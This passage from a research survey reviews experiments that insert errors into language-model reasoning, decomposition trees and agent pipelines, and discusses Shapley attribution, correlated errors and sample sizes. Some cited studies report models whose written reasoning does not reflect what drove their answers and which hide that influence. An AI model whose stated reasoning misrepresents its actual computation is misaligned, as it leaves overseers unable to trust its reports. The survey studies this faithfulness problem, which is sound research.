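| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.6 | 54.8 | 68.4 | 29.7 |

The smaller model followed the wrong step less often, but it isn't necessarily safer. If it gave some other wrong answer after the edit, the trial didn't count as a flip, though in a tree that error would still ruin the result. The results for this model are also less certain, since only 120 of its 250 original runs were correct and in the right format, compared with 224 for the larger model.

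Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model's written steps drive its answer, because a model might reread an edited step and follow it even if its own computation had gone another way. But copying internal activity may also miss some real dependence. Copying it for the relevant fact in the prompt, which ought to change everything afterwards, flipped only 83 percent of answers, so part of the gap between the two methods may reflect the limits of copying.

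The text edit is the more relevant test for a decomposition tree. A parent receives its subanswers as text, so replacing that text has the same effect as an error at the node below. The lower figure is relevant to whether a model's written reasoning reflects its internal computation.

### Differences between tasks

Jia and Mu tried to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the error. They inserted the same five kinds of false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct, into Gemma 2 9B's reasoning on two benchmarks. Each kind led to a wrong answer 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on the easier MMLU. Across MMLU subjects, the rate ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts, although every question had four options.

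In their statistical model, task difficulty accounts for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the type of error for only 0.8 percent. Their own figures for arithmetic suggest that the type of error can matter much more on a single task than across the whole collection. False statements led to wrong answers in only 19 to 24 percent of trials on three computational tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including multistep arithmetic, compared with 64.5 percent for changed numbers in multistep arithmetic.

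Han and colleagues inserted a complete flawed argument at the start of a model's private reasoning and let the model write the rest. Average scores on their benchmark, RFEval, were 24 percent for code, 28 percent for mathematics and 70 percent for legal questions. They suggest that a local error in code or mathematics must be corrected before the work can continue, which encourages silent corrections, while a legal argument can reach more than one defensible conclusion.

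A trial passes only if the inserted argument changes the model's reasoning or answer, and both that run and the original one pass the researchers' test for unexplained changes of position. The scores therefore don't measure how often final answers changed. A model that openly rejects the flawed argument and keeps its original answer fails. The tasks also differ in how many trials qualified. The inserted argument contradicted the model's original position in 47 percent of cases on reviews of papers, compared with 91 percent on questions about a given text.

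The largest effects come from questions with no correct answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a reason to leave out an item that nearly always appears, such as Einstein. The expected items appeared in more than 99 percent of lists without the insertion, which lowered that share by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason.

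The inserted text was more like an instruction than a wrong fact, and nothing in the question contradicted it. Results for trees made up of judgement questions, such as which of several risks matters most, may be closer to this result than to those for arithmetic.

### Differences between models

How often a model follows inserted errors doesn't consistently rise or fall with its size. Qwen3 4B followed wrong lookup steps more often than Qwen3 1.7B. In Han and colleagues' results, the score rose from 42 to 73 percent between Qwen3 8B and 32B, but fell from 32 to 28 percent between gpt-oss 20B and 120B.

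Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of their eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 175-billion-parameter model less often than those of a 13-billion-parameter one. They compared answers with and without reasoning rather than inserting mistakes. The two methods ranked the question sets similarly, so the result probably applies to inserted mistakes as well, but the researchers didn't test this at each model size.

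These results make sense if model size has two opposing effects. A more capable model is better at carrying out the steps that follow from a wrong subanswer, so it is more likely to reach the wrong answer that the subanswer implies. But it is also more likely to solve the question another way, which is usually impossible when the question uses made-up names but still possible in easy school science.

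Training also affects the score. Han and colleagues found that it fell after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, from 60 to 46 percent for MiMo 7B and from 61 to 51 percent for Olmo 3 7B. Model size also predicted recovery poorly when Dokme and colleagues studied agents' own mistakes. With a repair plan, Gemma 4 31B completed more recoveries than three open models with at least twice as many parameters.

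Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. Companies generally don't let outsiders edit the private reasoning of their best models, and Han and colleagues found that models often treated reasoning inserted into an ordinary prompt as coming from the user. Decomposition trees largely avoid these problems because their subanswers already arrive in a prompt, so an experimenter can replace them even when the model is available only through a company's servers.

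### The position of the error

An error late in a solution can appear to have a large effect simply because the solution states its final answer there. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Most of the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept the rest of the reasoning, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

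In another test, the reasoning was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63 to 100 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model and 1 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Similarly, if a node just below the root of a decomposition tree already proposes an answer to the root question, changing that answer may only test whether the root step copies it.

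Garcia also recommends asking each question with no reasoning. If the model does about as well without the solution, its ability to withstand errors is weak evidence of how it uses the solution. The equivalent in a tree is to run the root step with no subanswers.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured changes in confidence rather than in final answers. They corrupted one step, deleted all later steps, and recorded how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. On school mathematics, the average drop was between 61 and 97 percent for three models. On logic puzzles, it was 84 percent for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 21 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, but Gemma 2 9B became more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning was corrupted.

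They report that the loss peaks 70 to 85 percent of the way through a chain, and suggest that the remaining steps could be cut. Their evidence is weak. On the logic puzzles, two of the three models showed the greatest loss at the last step, so there would be nothing to cut. Deleting the steps after an error also means that a late error leaves an almost complete chain ending in a wrong result, while an early one leaves a fragment. The model may simply be following the last result in the chain, as in Garcia's experiment.

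A better way to find dispensable steps is to check when the model settles on its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated this point from the probability of the correct answer inside the network. Replacing the text of later steps changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. A step's position may also be a proxy for its role, since plans come before the calculations they call for, and Bogdan and colleagues found that the two differ in importance.

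Results differ in agent workflows because each stage has its own job. In *Sherlock* (2025), faults did the most harm at the final nodes, less at the first nodes, and the least in the middle. Later nodes could often correct a fault in the middle, but no later node could correct one at the end. Nodes that received many inputs were more vulnerable, while the number of nodes that used an output made little difference. The first nodes mattered because they could misread the instructions. In a decomposition tree, the step that splits the root question is the one that interprets the instructions, so the finding about first nodes shouldn't be applied to the nodes at the bottom.

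*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) compared errors in the task description that all agents shared with errors in a single agent's input. The shared errors lowered accuracy more in every combination of workflow and model. A wrong subanswer may similarly do more harm if it appears in several later subquestions.

*OrchestraBench* (2026) inserted one error into the first stage of pipelines with three to seven stages, all run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three types of error, including conflicting outputs, corrupted every later stage that the benchmark counted. An ambiguous instruction corrupted an average of 3.7 of 5 possible stages in the longest pipelines. A faulty tool result corrupted none at any length, because the agent redid the calculation by hand. The benchmark counts corrupted stages, not changed answers, and the number of corrupted stages rises regularly with pipeline length partly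 because of how the task was built.

Short chains can also hide error propagation when the model makes the errors itself. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B made seven errors in chains of four tool calls, and six of them fell on the last call, where there was no later call to affect. This made the model appear immune to error propagation, but its errors did spread in chains of six calls.

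### Trees with several levels

No published experiment appears to have replaced subanswers in a recursive tree of several levels and recomputed their ancestors. The flat lists used by Radhakrishnan et al. and Somov et al. have only one level below the root. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) calls its setup "hierarchical", but it has only one supervisor and one worker.

*Hi-Q* (2026) comes closer, with a system that splits questions repeatedly. It split the root question in several ways, ran each split through the full system and took a majority vote. The vote improved accuracy only slightly, which the paper interprets as a sign that early decomposition errors rarely reach the final answer. That could be right, since the system returns "unresolved" when it can't find an answer and can then refine the question. But voting would also help little if the different splits led to the same mistakes.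 Replacing subanswers directly would distinguish between the two explanations.

Theoretical work has mostly assumed what such an experiment would measure. *Odds Law* (2026) considers a tree in which every question above the bottom level splits into b subquestions. If each bottom node is right with probability p, and each combining step is right with probability c when its inputs are right, then the reliability r of a tree with d levels below the root is

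r(d) = c × r(d − 1)^b, with r(0) = p.

When p and c are equal, this reduces to (1 − e)^N, the formula for independent errors that always ruin the root answer. With both at 99 percent, a tree of 121 nodes gives the right root answer about 30 percent of the time. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) also assumes that a parent needs every child to be right, because the children work on different subtasks and can't back each other up. It notes that earlier experiments on error propagation provide no law relating success to depth.

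The rates from flat lists and linear chains can't be used to estimate how often an error deep in a tree reaches the root, either. If each ancestor independently passed on an error 34 percent of the time, an error four levels below the root would reach it 1.3 percent of the time. At 88 percent, it would reach the root 60 percent of the time. But neither figure was measured as a rate per level, and independence is doubtful because once a parent has turned a wrong subanswer into a plausible result, the next ancestor may be less likely to catch the error.

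### Why the rates can't be pooled

The rate at which inserted errors change the final answer can vary widely for the same model, depending on which substitutes the experimenter counts. Suppose 40 percent of the substitutes imply a different root answer, and the model follows those 85 percent of the time. An experimenter who counts every substitute will report a rate of 34 percent, while one who counts only those that imply a different answer will report 85 percent. The experiments below differ in which substitutes they count and in several other ways.

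| Experiment | Structure and models | What was inserted | What the model redid | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | chain of thought; one model | a model-written mistake in one sentence | everything after it | 7–52%, by question set | any change of answer, averaged over positions |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | chain of thought; one model | a model-written mistake in one step | everything after it | 9.6% | any change of answer |
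| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | flat list of subquestions, one context or separate contexts; one model | a model-written wrong subanswer | everything after it | 28.7% or 33.6% | any change of answer |
| Jia and Mu | chain of thought; Gemma 2 9B | a changed number or operation, or a false statement | everything after it | 4–41%, by benchmark | right answers that became wrong |
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | lookup of 2–6 steps; Qwen3 4B | another name, as text | everything after it | 88.2% | changes to the one answer implied |
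| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | lookup of 2–6 steps; Qwen3 4B | internal activity for another name | everything after it | 76.9% | changes to the one answer implied |
| Han and colleagues | private reasoning; 12 models | a whole flawed argument | all later reasoning and the answer | 24–70%, by task | changes in reasoning or answer, with every shift explained |
| Hao and colleagues | private reasoning; three models | a reason to omit an item | all later reasoning and the list | 56–93 points | fall in the share of lists with the item |
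| Garcia | worked solutions; Qwen 2.5 3B | errors throughout the last third | the final answer only | 76 points with an answer line, 4 without | fall in accuracy |
| Ye and colleagues | chain of thought; three models | one wrong step, with later steps deleted | the final answer only | −52% to 97%, by task and model | loss of confidence in the right answer |
| *OrchestraBench* | pipeline of 3–7 stages; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one error at the first stage | all later stages | none to all, by type of error | later stages corrupted |

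## Errors that matter only in combination

Most experiments with inserted errors change one step at a time, which can make an important node seem unimportant. Suppose a root step should answer "yes" if either of two sources supports a claim. One node checks source A, another checks source B, and both correctly answer "yes". If an experimenter changes only one of these answers to "no", the root answer stays "yes" because of the other, so both nodes appear to have zero influence. But if both are wrong in the same run, the root answer is wrong too.

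*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) makes the same objection to methods that look for the step that made an agent fail. Changing single steps can't reveal a failure that several steps cause jointly.

### All, any or majority

The number of errors needed to change a parent's answer depends on the parent's rule and on the correct subanswers. The table gives the smallest such number for a parent with three yes-or-no subanswers.

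| Correct subanswers | "Yes" needs all three | "Yes" needs any one | "Yes" needs a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| three yes | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| two yes, one no | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| one yes, two no | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| three no | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A parent that needs only one "yes" still answers correctly when all three subanswers should be "yes" and two of them are wrong, but a single false "yes" makes its answer wrong when all three should be "no". An experimenter who tests only true claims will therefore overestimate how well such a parent tolerates errors.

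The rule a parent uses to combine subanswers also has a large effect on how often it fails. Suppose all three correct subanswers are "yes" and each node errs independently 5 percent of the time. A parent that needs all three to be "yes" will be wrong 14 percent of the time, and one that takes a majority will be wrong 0.7 percent of the time. One that needs only a single "yes" will be wrong about once in 8,000 runs.

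Errors can also cancel. In the tree for 47 × 36, changing 1,410 to 1,400 makes the root answer wrong, and so does changing 282 to 292, but with both changes the sum is still 1,692.

### Redundancy in documents and reasoning

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, directly compared single and joint changes, using documents instead of trees. They gave models six pages from a long report and asked about a fact that appeared in more than one place, such as a chart and a sentence describing it. They hid either the location the benchmark lists as the evidence or every location where they had found the fact. The table covers only questions the model answered correctly with nothing hidden.

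| Model | Questions | Still right with the listed location hidden (%) | Still right with every known location hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29 | 86 | 31 |
| InternVL3 8B | 26 | 77 | 31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94 | 53 |
| Qwen3 4B (text only) | 25 | 76 | 20 |

For 41 to 56 percent of these questions, hiding the listed location wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact. Some answers stayed the same even in the joint test because the value was still visible somewhere, such as in a figure. The samples are small, and the researchers chose these questions because the fact had copies. In a more representative sample from the same benchmark, about one question in five had such a copy.

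Replacing one subanswer tests whether that location in the tree is necessary. To test whether the final answer depends on the fact, an experimenter has to replace every subanswer that states the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used.

Mathematical reasoning can also be redundant. An appendix to *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* describes four ways of changing a single step, such as deleting or paraphrasing it. In "a vast majority of cases", none of them meaningfully affected how often the model reached the right answer, apparently because other steps contained the same information.

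This result covers five models and two sets of mathematics problems. The study kept only problems that a model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning, so the models didn't simply know the answers. But the appendix gives no percentages and doesn't define what counts as a meaningful effect. The result suggests that a model can usually manage without any one step. None of the four changes inserted a wrong answer, so the study didn't test whether a model can usually withstand a false step.

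The main experiment removed many steps from each chain. It started from the shortest opening stretch that produced the right answer, then deleted steps as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text stayed plausible. On average, 18 to 31 percent of the steps were left, depending on the model and problem set. By design, no single remaining step could then be removed. A step that is dispensable in the full chain can therefore become essential once the steps that duplicate it are gone.

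Influence can also be spread over many steps that don't duplicate one another. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. In a tree of judgement questions, several subanswers that each slightly favour a wrong conclusion could have a similar effect, and tests of single nodes might not detect any of them.

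### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint effect among the nodes that produce it. A node's Shapley value is the amount its error adds to the probability of a wrong root answer when errors are introduced one node at a time, averaged over every possible order.

Let N be the set of n nodes under test, and let v(S) be the probability that the root answer is wrong when the nodes in a set S are wrong and the others are right. The value for node k, in the standard form that Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) give in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, is

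φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain k, and |S| is the number of nodes in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the nodes in S come before k. The second is the harm that k's error adds at that point.

With two sources, there are only two orders. In each order, the first error adds 0 and the second adds 1. A and B each come first in one order and second in the other, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. Shapley values always add up to the effect of making every node wrong, which here is 1.

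| Parent, when every correct subanswer is "yes" | Effect of one error | Sum of single effects | Effect of all errors together | Shapley value of each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs both of two | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| needs either of two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| needs a majority of three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The first two rows have the same Shapley values, although any single error makes the first parent wrong and no single error makes the second wrong. If each node errs independently 5 percent of the time, the first parent fails in 9.75 percent of runs and the second in 0.25 percent. Shapley values are useful for finding nodes that single substitutions miss, but they don't show this difference, so they have to be reported alongside the single effects.

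### Shah's planted failure

Shah tested a Shapley estimator on an artificial three-step run in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. This has the same structure as the two sources, except that Shah starts from a failed run and redraws its steps instead of corrupting a good run. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about 0 for the third, and they added up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91.

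Shah gives that total as 1 − q², which makes q equal to 0.3. The result follows if q is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong again. With both steps redrawn, the run still fails with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so redrawing both removes 0.91 of the failure. If we redraw either step alone while the other stays bad, the run fails with probability 0.3, so each step has an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, more than the whole failure, because either repair can prevent the same bad outcome and each gets full credit for it. If redrawn steps always went right, the effects would add up to 2.

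Measuring each step's effect after redrawing the other makes the total too small instead. The first redraw lowers the failure rate to 0.3 and the second lowers it to 0.09, so each step's effect is 0.21 and the two add up to only 0.42. The Shapley value averages a step's effects in the two cases, giving (0.7 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455, which is close to both of Shah's estimates.

The check shows that the estimator works on a three-step case with a known answer. Larger trees have too many possible sets of errors to test them all. A tree that splits each question into three, down to three levels below the root, has 39 subanswers and about 550 billion such sets. Shah therefore samples random orders and also runs each one in reverse. The method reruns a set each time it comes up, because reusing the earlier result would make the estimates look more certain than they are. Each set still needs its own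 evaluation, and *MaxShapley* (2025) makes the same point about dividing credit among the sources behind a generated search answer.

Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns. In their method, a language model reads the record of one run and works out which agents' contributions were enough to support each part of the answer. It writes this as a logical expression, such as "A and B, or C", from which code can calculate the Shapley values. In a medical workflow with three agents, the method took 86 percent fewer model calls than running every subset, and its rankings correlated well with those from running every subset (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

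However, these values measure what an agent contributed, not how much harm it could do. In another workflow, the last agent had a very low value because it only merged and formatted the others' work, but deliberately disrupting it still caused a large drop in the score. For a tree, the calculation is more reliable if code combines the subanswers, because v(S) then follows directly from the combining rule and the chosen substitutes.

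### Testing pairs and random sets

Substituting two subanswers at a time takes less compute. There are 741 pairs among 39 nodes. In 63 of them, one node is an ancestor of the other, and in a strict tree the substitute at the ancestor overwrites the effect of the lower one. Excluding these leaves 678 pairs to test.

The structure of a strict tree can reduce the number much further. Errors on separate branches can interact only at the lowest node above both, and only if each has changed a subanswer that this node receives. The experimenter can therefore test combinations of siblings and rerun only their parent. In the 39-node tree, each of the 13 parents has three pairs of children and one set of three, which makes 52 combinations. Substituting a wrong answer at one parent at a time then shows whether the error would reach the root. This shortcut assumes that the wrong answers a parent produces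 resemble the ones the experimenter substitutes for them. It also fails if later subquestions include earlier subanswers.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* offers some support for building up from local measurements. It measures how each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, then combines these measurements along the workflow. Its predictions of how strongly different systems respond to errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the responses directly. But the model is linear, so it always predicts that two errors together have the sum of their separate effects, and it would miss the problem with the two sources.

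An experimenter who can't test every combination has to choose which ones to test. Nodes that state the same fact are obvious candidates to test together, but asking a language model which steps matter may not help much. For every model and problem set in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important*, removing steps in an order chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro left more of the chain than removing them in random order.

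Random sets of errors can show whether combinations matter. In each trial, the experimenter gives each node k a wrong answer with probability e(k), the node's natural error rate, and reruns the ancestors. The wrong answers are ones the solver has produced. The experimenter then subtracts the baseline from the share of wrong root answers and compares the result with the sum of e(k) × I(k) over all nodes, where I(k) is the influence of node k measured by changing that node alone.

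If the root fails more often than the sum predicts, some errors do more harm together than separately. When the two sources each err independently 5 percent of the time, the sum is zero but the root fails in 0.25 percent of trials. If the root fails less often than the sum predicts, the errors overlap or cancel. Some shortfall is normal, because a trial with two fatal errors counts as only one failure. For example, if 39 nodes each err independently 1 percent of the time and every error is fatal, the sum is 39 percent but the root fails in only 32 percent of trials.

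Most of these trials are uninformative if errors are rare. At an error rate of 1 percent per node, 68 percent of trials contain no error and another 27 percent contain exactly one, which the single substitutions already cover. The experimenter can run only trials with two or more errors and weight the results by their frequency, 6 percent. Harmful combinations can therefore add at most 6 percentage points to the root's failure rate if errors are independent. At 5 percent per node, 59 percent of trials contain two or more errors, so combinations could matter far more.

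A gap between the two rates doesn't show which nodes are responsible. One way to look for them is to fit a linear model that predicts the root answer from which nodes were wrong. Yuan and colleagues did something similar with 128 random deletions per document. When a fact had copies, its listed location received about a third of the usual score, while all the copies together received about as much as a single location normally does. A linear fit can therefore find a group of redundant nodes, but each one may look unimportant by itself.

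### Errors with a shared cause

The limit of 6 percentage points depends on the nodes' errors being independent, which is doubtful when one model answers every node. Suppose the two nodes that check sources A and B each err on 5 percent of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25 percent of questions. But if all the errors fell on the same tenth of the questions, where the wording is confusing and each node independently errs half the time, both would be wrong on 2.5 percent of questions, ten times as many. Each node's error rate would still be 5 percent.

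In this example, the errors are independent within each question, and averaging over questions hides the connection between errors. The experimenter should therefore draw random sets using error rates measured separately for each question. If two nodes read the same faulty document, this isn't enough, because an error in the document can make both wrong. The experimenter should then corrupt the document and rerun every node that reads it.

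It also matters whether the nodes make the same mistake. Suppose three nodes each give a year and the parent takes the majority. Two wrong nodes can outvote a correct one only if they give the same year. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates two quantities for a pair of models: how often both are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An experimenter could use the corresponding rates for two sibling nodes to decide how often to corrupt both and how often to insert the same wrong answer in both.

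In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often hundreds of models agreed on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60 percent of the time, versus the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Some agreement probably arises because certain wrong options are more tempting, but such agreement would still mislead a majority vote.

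Using a different model for each sibling may therefore help less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Records of failed runs can suggest which errors to insert together. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre et al., 2026) looked for pairs of error types where one usually came before the other and the later one was more common in runs that contained the earlier one. It then tested some of these links by repairing the earlier error, replaying the run with the original tool outputs, and asking a model whether the later error was still there. If the later error disappears, the earlier one probably caused it. If it remains, the two may have a common cause, or the effect may have passed through a tool output that the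 replay held fixed. Siblings in a strict tree can't see each other's answers, so if they err together more often than chance predicts, the cause must be something they share, such as the model, the wording of the question or a source.

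## How many trials are needed and what they cost

Results from the same tree tend to be similar, so ten substitutions in one tree provide less information than one substitution in each of ten trees. An experimenter therefore has to decide how to spread the trials across trees as well as how many to run.

A measured flip rate varies for three reasons. Some trees are more fragile than others, some nodes within a tree matter more than others, and the same substitution can change the root answer in one rerun but not in the next. Running more reruns per node does little to reduce the variation between nodes or between trees, and testing more nodes per tree does little to reduce the variation between trees.

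| What the experimenter wants to know | What to add |
|---|---|
| Does this node endanger this root answer? | repeated runs, and more of the wrong answers the node tends to give |
| Do nodes near the root matter more than nodes at the bottom? | nodes at each depth, in many trees |
| How often are errors in trees of this kind fatal? | trees |

### Margins and correlated trials

The bottom row of the table asks for the *fatal fraction*, the share of substituted errors that prove fatal. If the true fraction is p, the number of independent trials needed to estimate it within a margin m at 95 percent confidence is

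n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

For a fraction near 0.3 and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323 trials. Halving the margin requires four times as many trials.

Trials in the same tree aren't independent. If ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same tree, then T trees with N nodes each are worth only

T × N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent trials. With 40 trees, 10 nodes each and ρ = 0.2, the 400 trials are worth 400 / 2.8, or about 143. The margin is then 7.5 points, whereas 400 independent trials would give 4.5. Testing more nodes in the same trees helps less and less, because the total can never exceed T/ρ, which is 200 here. With these 40 trees, no number of nodes will bring the margin down to 5 points.

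A pilot can provide a rough estimate of ρ. The experimenter calculates the fatal fraction in each tree and compares the variance of these fractions with the variance expected from independent trials, p(1 − p)/N. If the observed variance is 2.8 times as large and each tree has 10 trials, then ρ = (2.8 − 1)/9 = 0.2.

### Intervals for small samples

The textbook 95 percent interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when there are few trials or few flips. After no flips in 20 trials it gives 0 ± 0, which wrongly implies that the flip rate is exactly zero. A substitution that flips the root answer 14 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of producing no flips in 20 trials, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the flip rate is therefore about 14 percent. When there are no flips, 3/n approximates this limit, so getting it below 1 percent takes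 about 300 trials without a flip.

The Wilson interval is a better general choice. With z = 1.96 and an observed rate p, it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For three flips in ten trials, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 11 to 60 percent, while the standard normal-approximation interval runs from 2 to 58 percent. Shah uses Wilson intervals for the share of bad outcomes and a bootstrap for differences between shares.

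The Wilson interval also assumes independent trials, so it is too narrow for results pooled over nodes in the same trees. A bootstrap over whole trees avoids this. The experimenter draws 40 trees at random from the 40 tested, allowing repeats, recalculates the fatal fraction, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, do the same with groups of records from the same task. Like the textbook formula, though, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width if no trial flipped.

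These intervals can be wide even in a careful experiment. Canale and Soulis had 13 models propose repairs for 62 failed agent runs and tested each repair with five continuations. Bootstrapping over the runs gave intervals of about 10 points either way. The models' scores ranged from 32 to 51 points, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

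### Picking out individual nodes

Measuring one node precisely takes about as many repeats as measuring a whole collection of trees. Du and colleagues used 50 continuations from each step of a chain of thought. In the worst case, where the success rate is near one half, comparing the rates before and after a step then has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 28 points. Detecting a change of 10 points would take about 392 continuations on each side:

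n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² = 392.

They got round this by pooling continuations across steps. If a run of steps has no effect, the success rate is the same throughout, so 25 such steps provide 1,250 continuations for estimating it. They looked for points where the rate jumped from one steady level to another. Then they split the continuations in half, picked out important steps using one half and checked them against the other. With pooling, 97 to 99 percent of the chosen steps passed. When they tested each step by itself, only 10 to 36 percent passed, and the estimated effects shrank to between 15 and 59 percent of their original size.

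The shrinkage is expected when choosing the largest of many noisy measurements, because they are partly large by chance. The same will happen when ranking 39 nodes from a few repeats each. Even if no node had any effect, a test at the 5 percent level would flag about two of them. An experimenter can avoid inflated estimates by choosing nodes with half of the repeats and estimating their influence with the other half. Pooling is harder in a tree because nodes on separate branches have no order, although an experimenter could pool nodes that do the same job, such as all the date lookups.

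### Handling the baseline flip rate

The baseline flip rate depends on where a rerun starts, so the experimenter has to measure it at the node under test. When Canale and Soulis restarted their 62 failed runs at the first irreversible action and changed nothing, 3.5 percent of the continuations succeeded, compared with 27.7 percent when they restarted from randomly chosen steps. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, because they had kept only runs that rarely succeeded when restarted at the first irreversible action.

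In one of the runs, the unchanged continuation succeeded in none of five attempts from step 34, three of five from step 42, and one of five from step 43. A repair that one model proposed at step 42 succeeded in none of five attempts. The repair seems to have done harm, but without the baseline of three successes from the same step, it would have looked only ineffective.

Averaging over many cases makes up for few repeats of each. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered a model's parameters to suppress a single reasoning step, then compared four answers from the altered model and four from the original with a set of reference answers. The "excess flip rate" is the altered model's flip rate minus the original's. Four answers give little information about one step, but the researchers averaged over 100 steps they had scored as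 important and 100 scored as unimportant.

Let p₁ be the rate of wrong root answers with the substitute, and p₀ the rate in unchanged reruns. With n₁ and n₀ independent trials, the difference and its margin are

p₁ − p₀ ± 1.96√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀).

If 30 of 100 reruns fail with the substitute subanswer and 8 of 100 fail without it, the difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points.

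This difference is the average effect of the substitute on the failure rate. The share of runs that the substitute caused to fail may be larger, because the substitute may also make some runs succeed that would have failed. That share lies between p₁ − p₀ and the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀. In the example, it is between 22 and 30 percent, which is narrow enough to be useful. But if the failure rate rises from 40 to 50 percent, the share could be anything from 10 to 50 percent.

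A high baseline failure rate also limits how much a substitute can raise the failure rate. Suppose a substitute makes half of the otherwise correct runs fail and corrects none of the others. It raises the failure rate by 50 percentage points in a tree that otherwise never fails, but by only 30 points in a tree that already fails 40 percent of the time, because only 60 percent of that tree's runs would have been correct. If the substitute corrects no runs, dividing the increase by 1 − p₀ gives the share of otherwise correct runs that it makes fail, which is 50 percent in both trees.

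A report should therefore give both rates as well as the difference between them. An experimenter may also exclude trees that often fail when rerun unchanged, as long as the report gives the number excluded and doesn't extend the result to unstable trees.

#### Paired comparisons

The difference is best calculated within each tree and then averaged over trees, because a hard question raises the failure rate both with and without the substitute. The same applies when comparing two kinds of node or two tree designs. In one of Canale and Soulis's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45 points (interval 34 to 56) when it could choose which step to repair and 28 points (interval 17 to 39) when it had to repair the last one. These intervals overlap, but both scores came from the same 62 runs, and the average difference within runs was 17 points, with an interval from 6 to 28, which excludes zero.

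### Counting the calls

Replacing each of the 39 subanswers in the three-level tree once takes 102 model calls if the experimenter reuses the stored answers and each ancestor needs one call.

| Level below the root | Nodes | Ancestors to rerun for each | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| Total | 39 | | 102 |

Rerunning all 40 nodes for every substitution would take up to 39 × 40 = 1,560 calls. The saving grows with depth. A tree with a fourth level has 120 subanswers, and a pass takes 426 calls instead of up to 14,520.

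Testing three substitutes at each node, five times each, raises the number of calls from 102 to 1,530. With 15 trials per node, a flip rate of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. That is enough to separate nodes that almost always change the root answer from those that almost never do, but not to rank the nodes in between.

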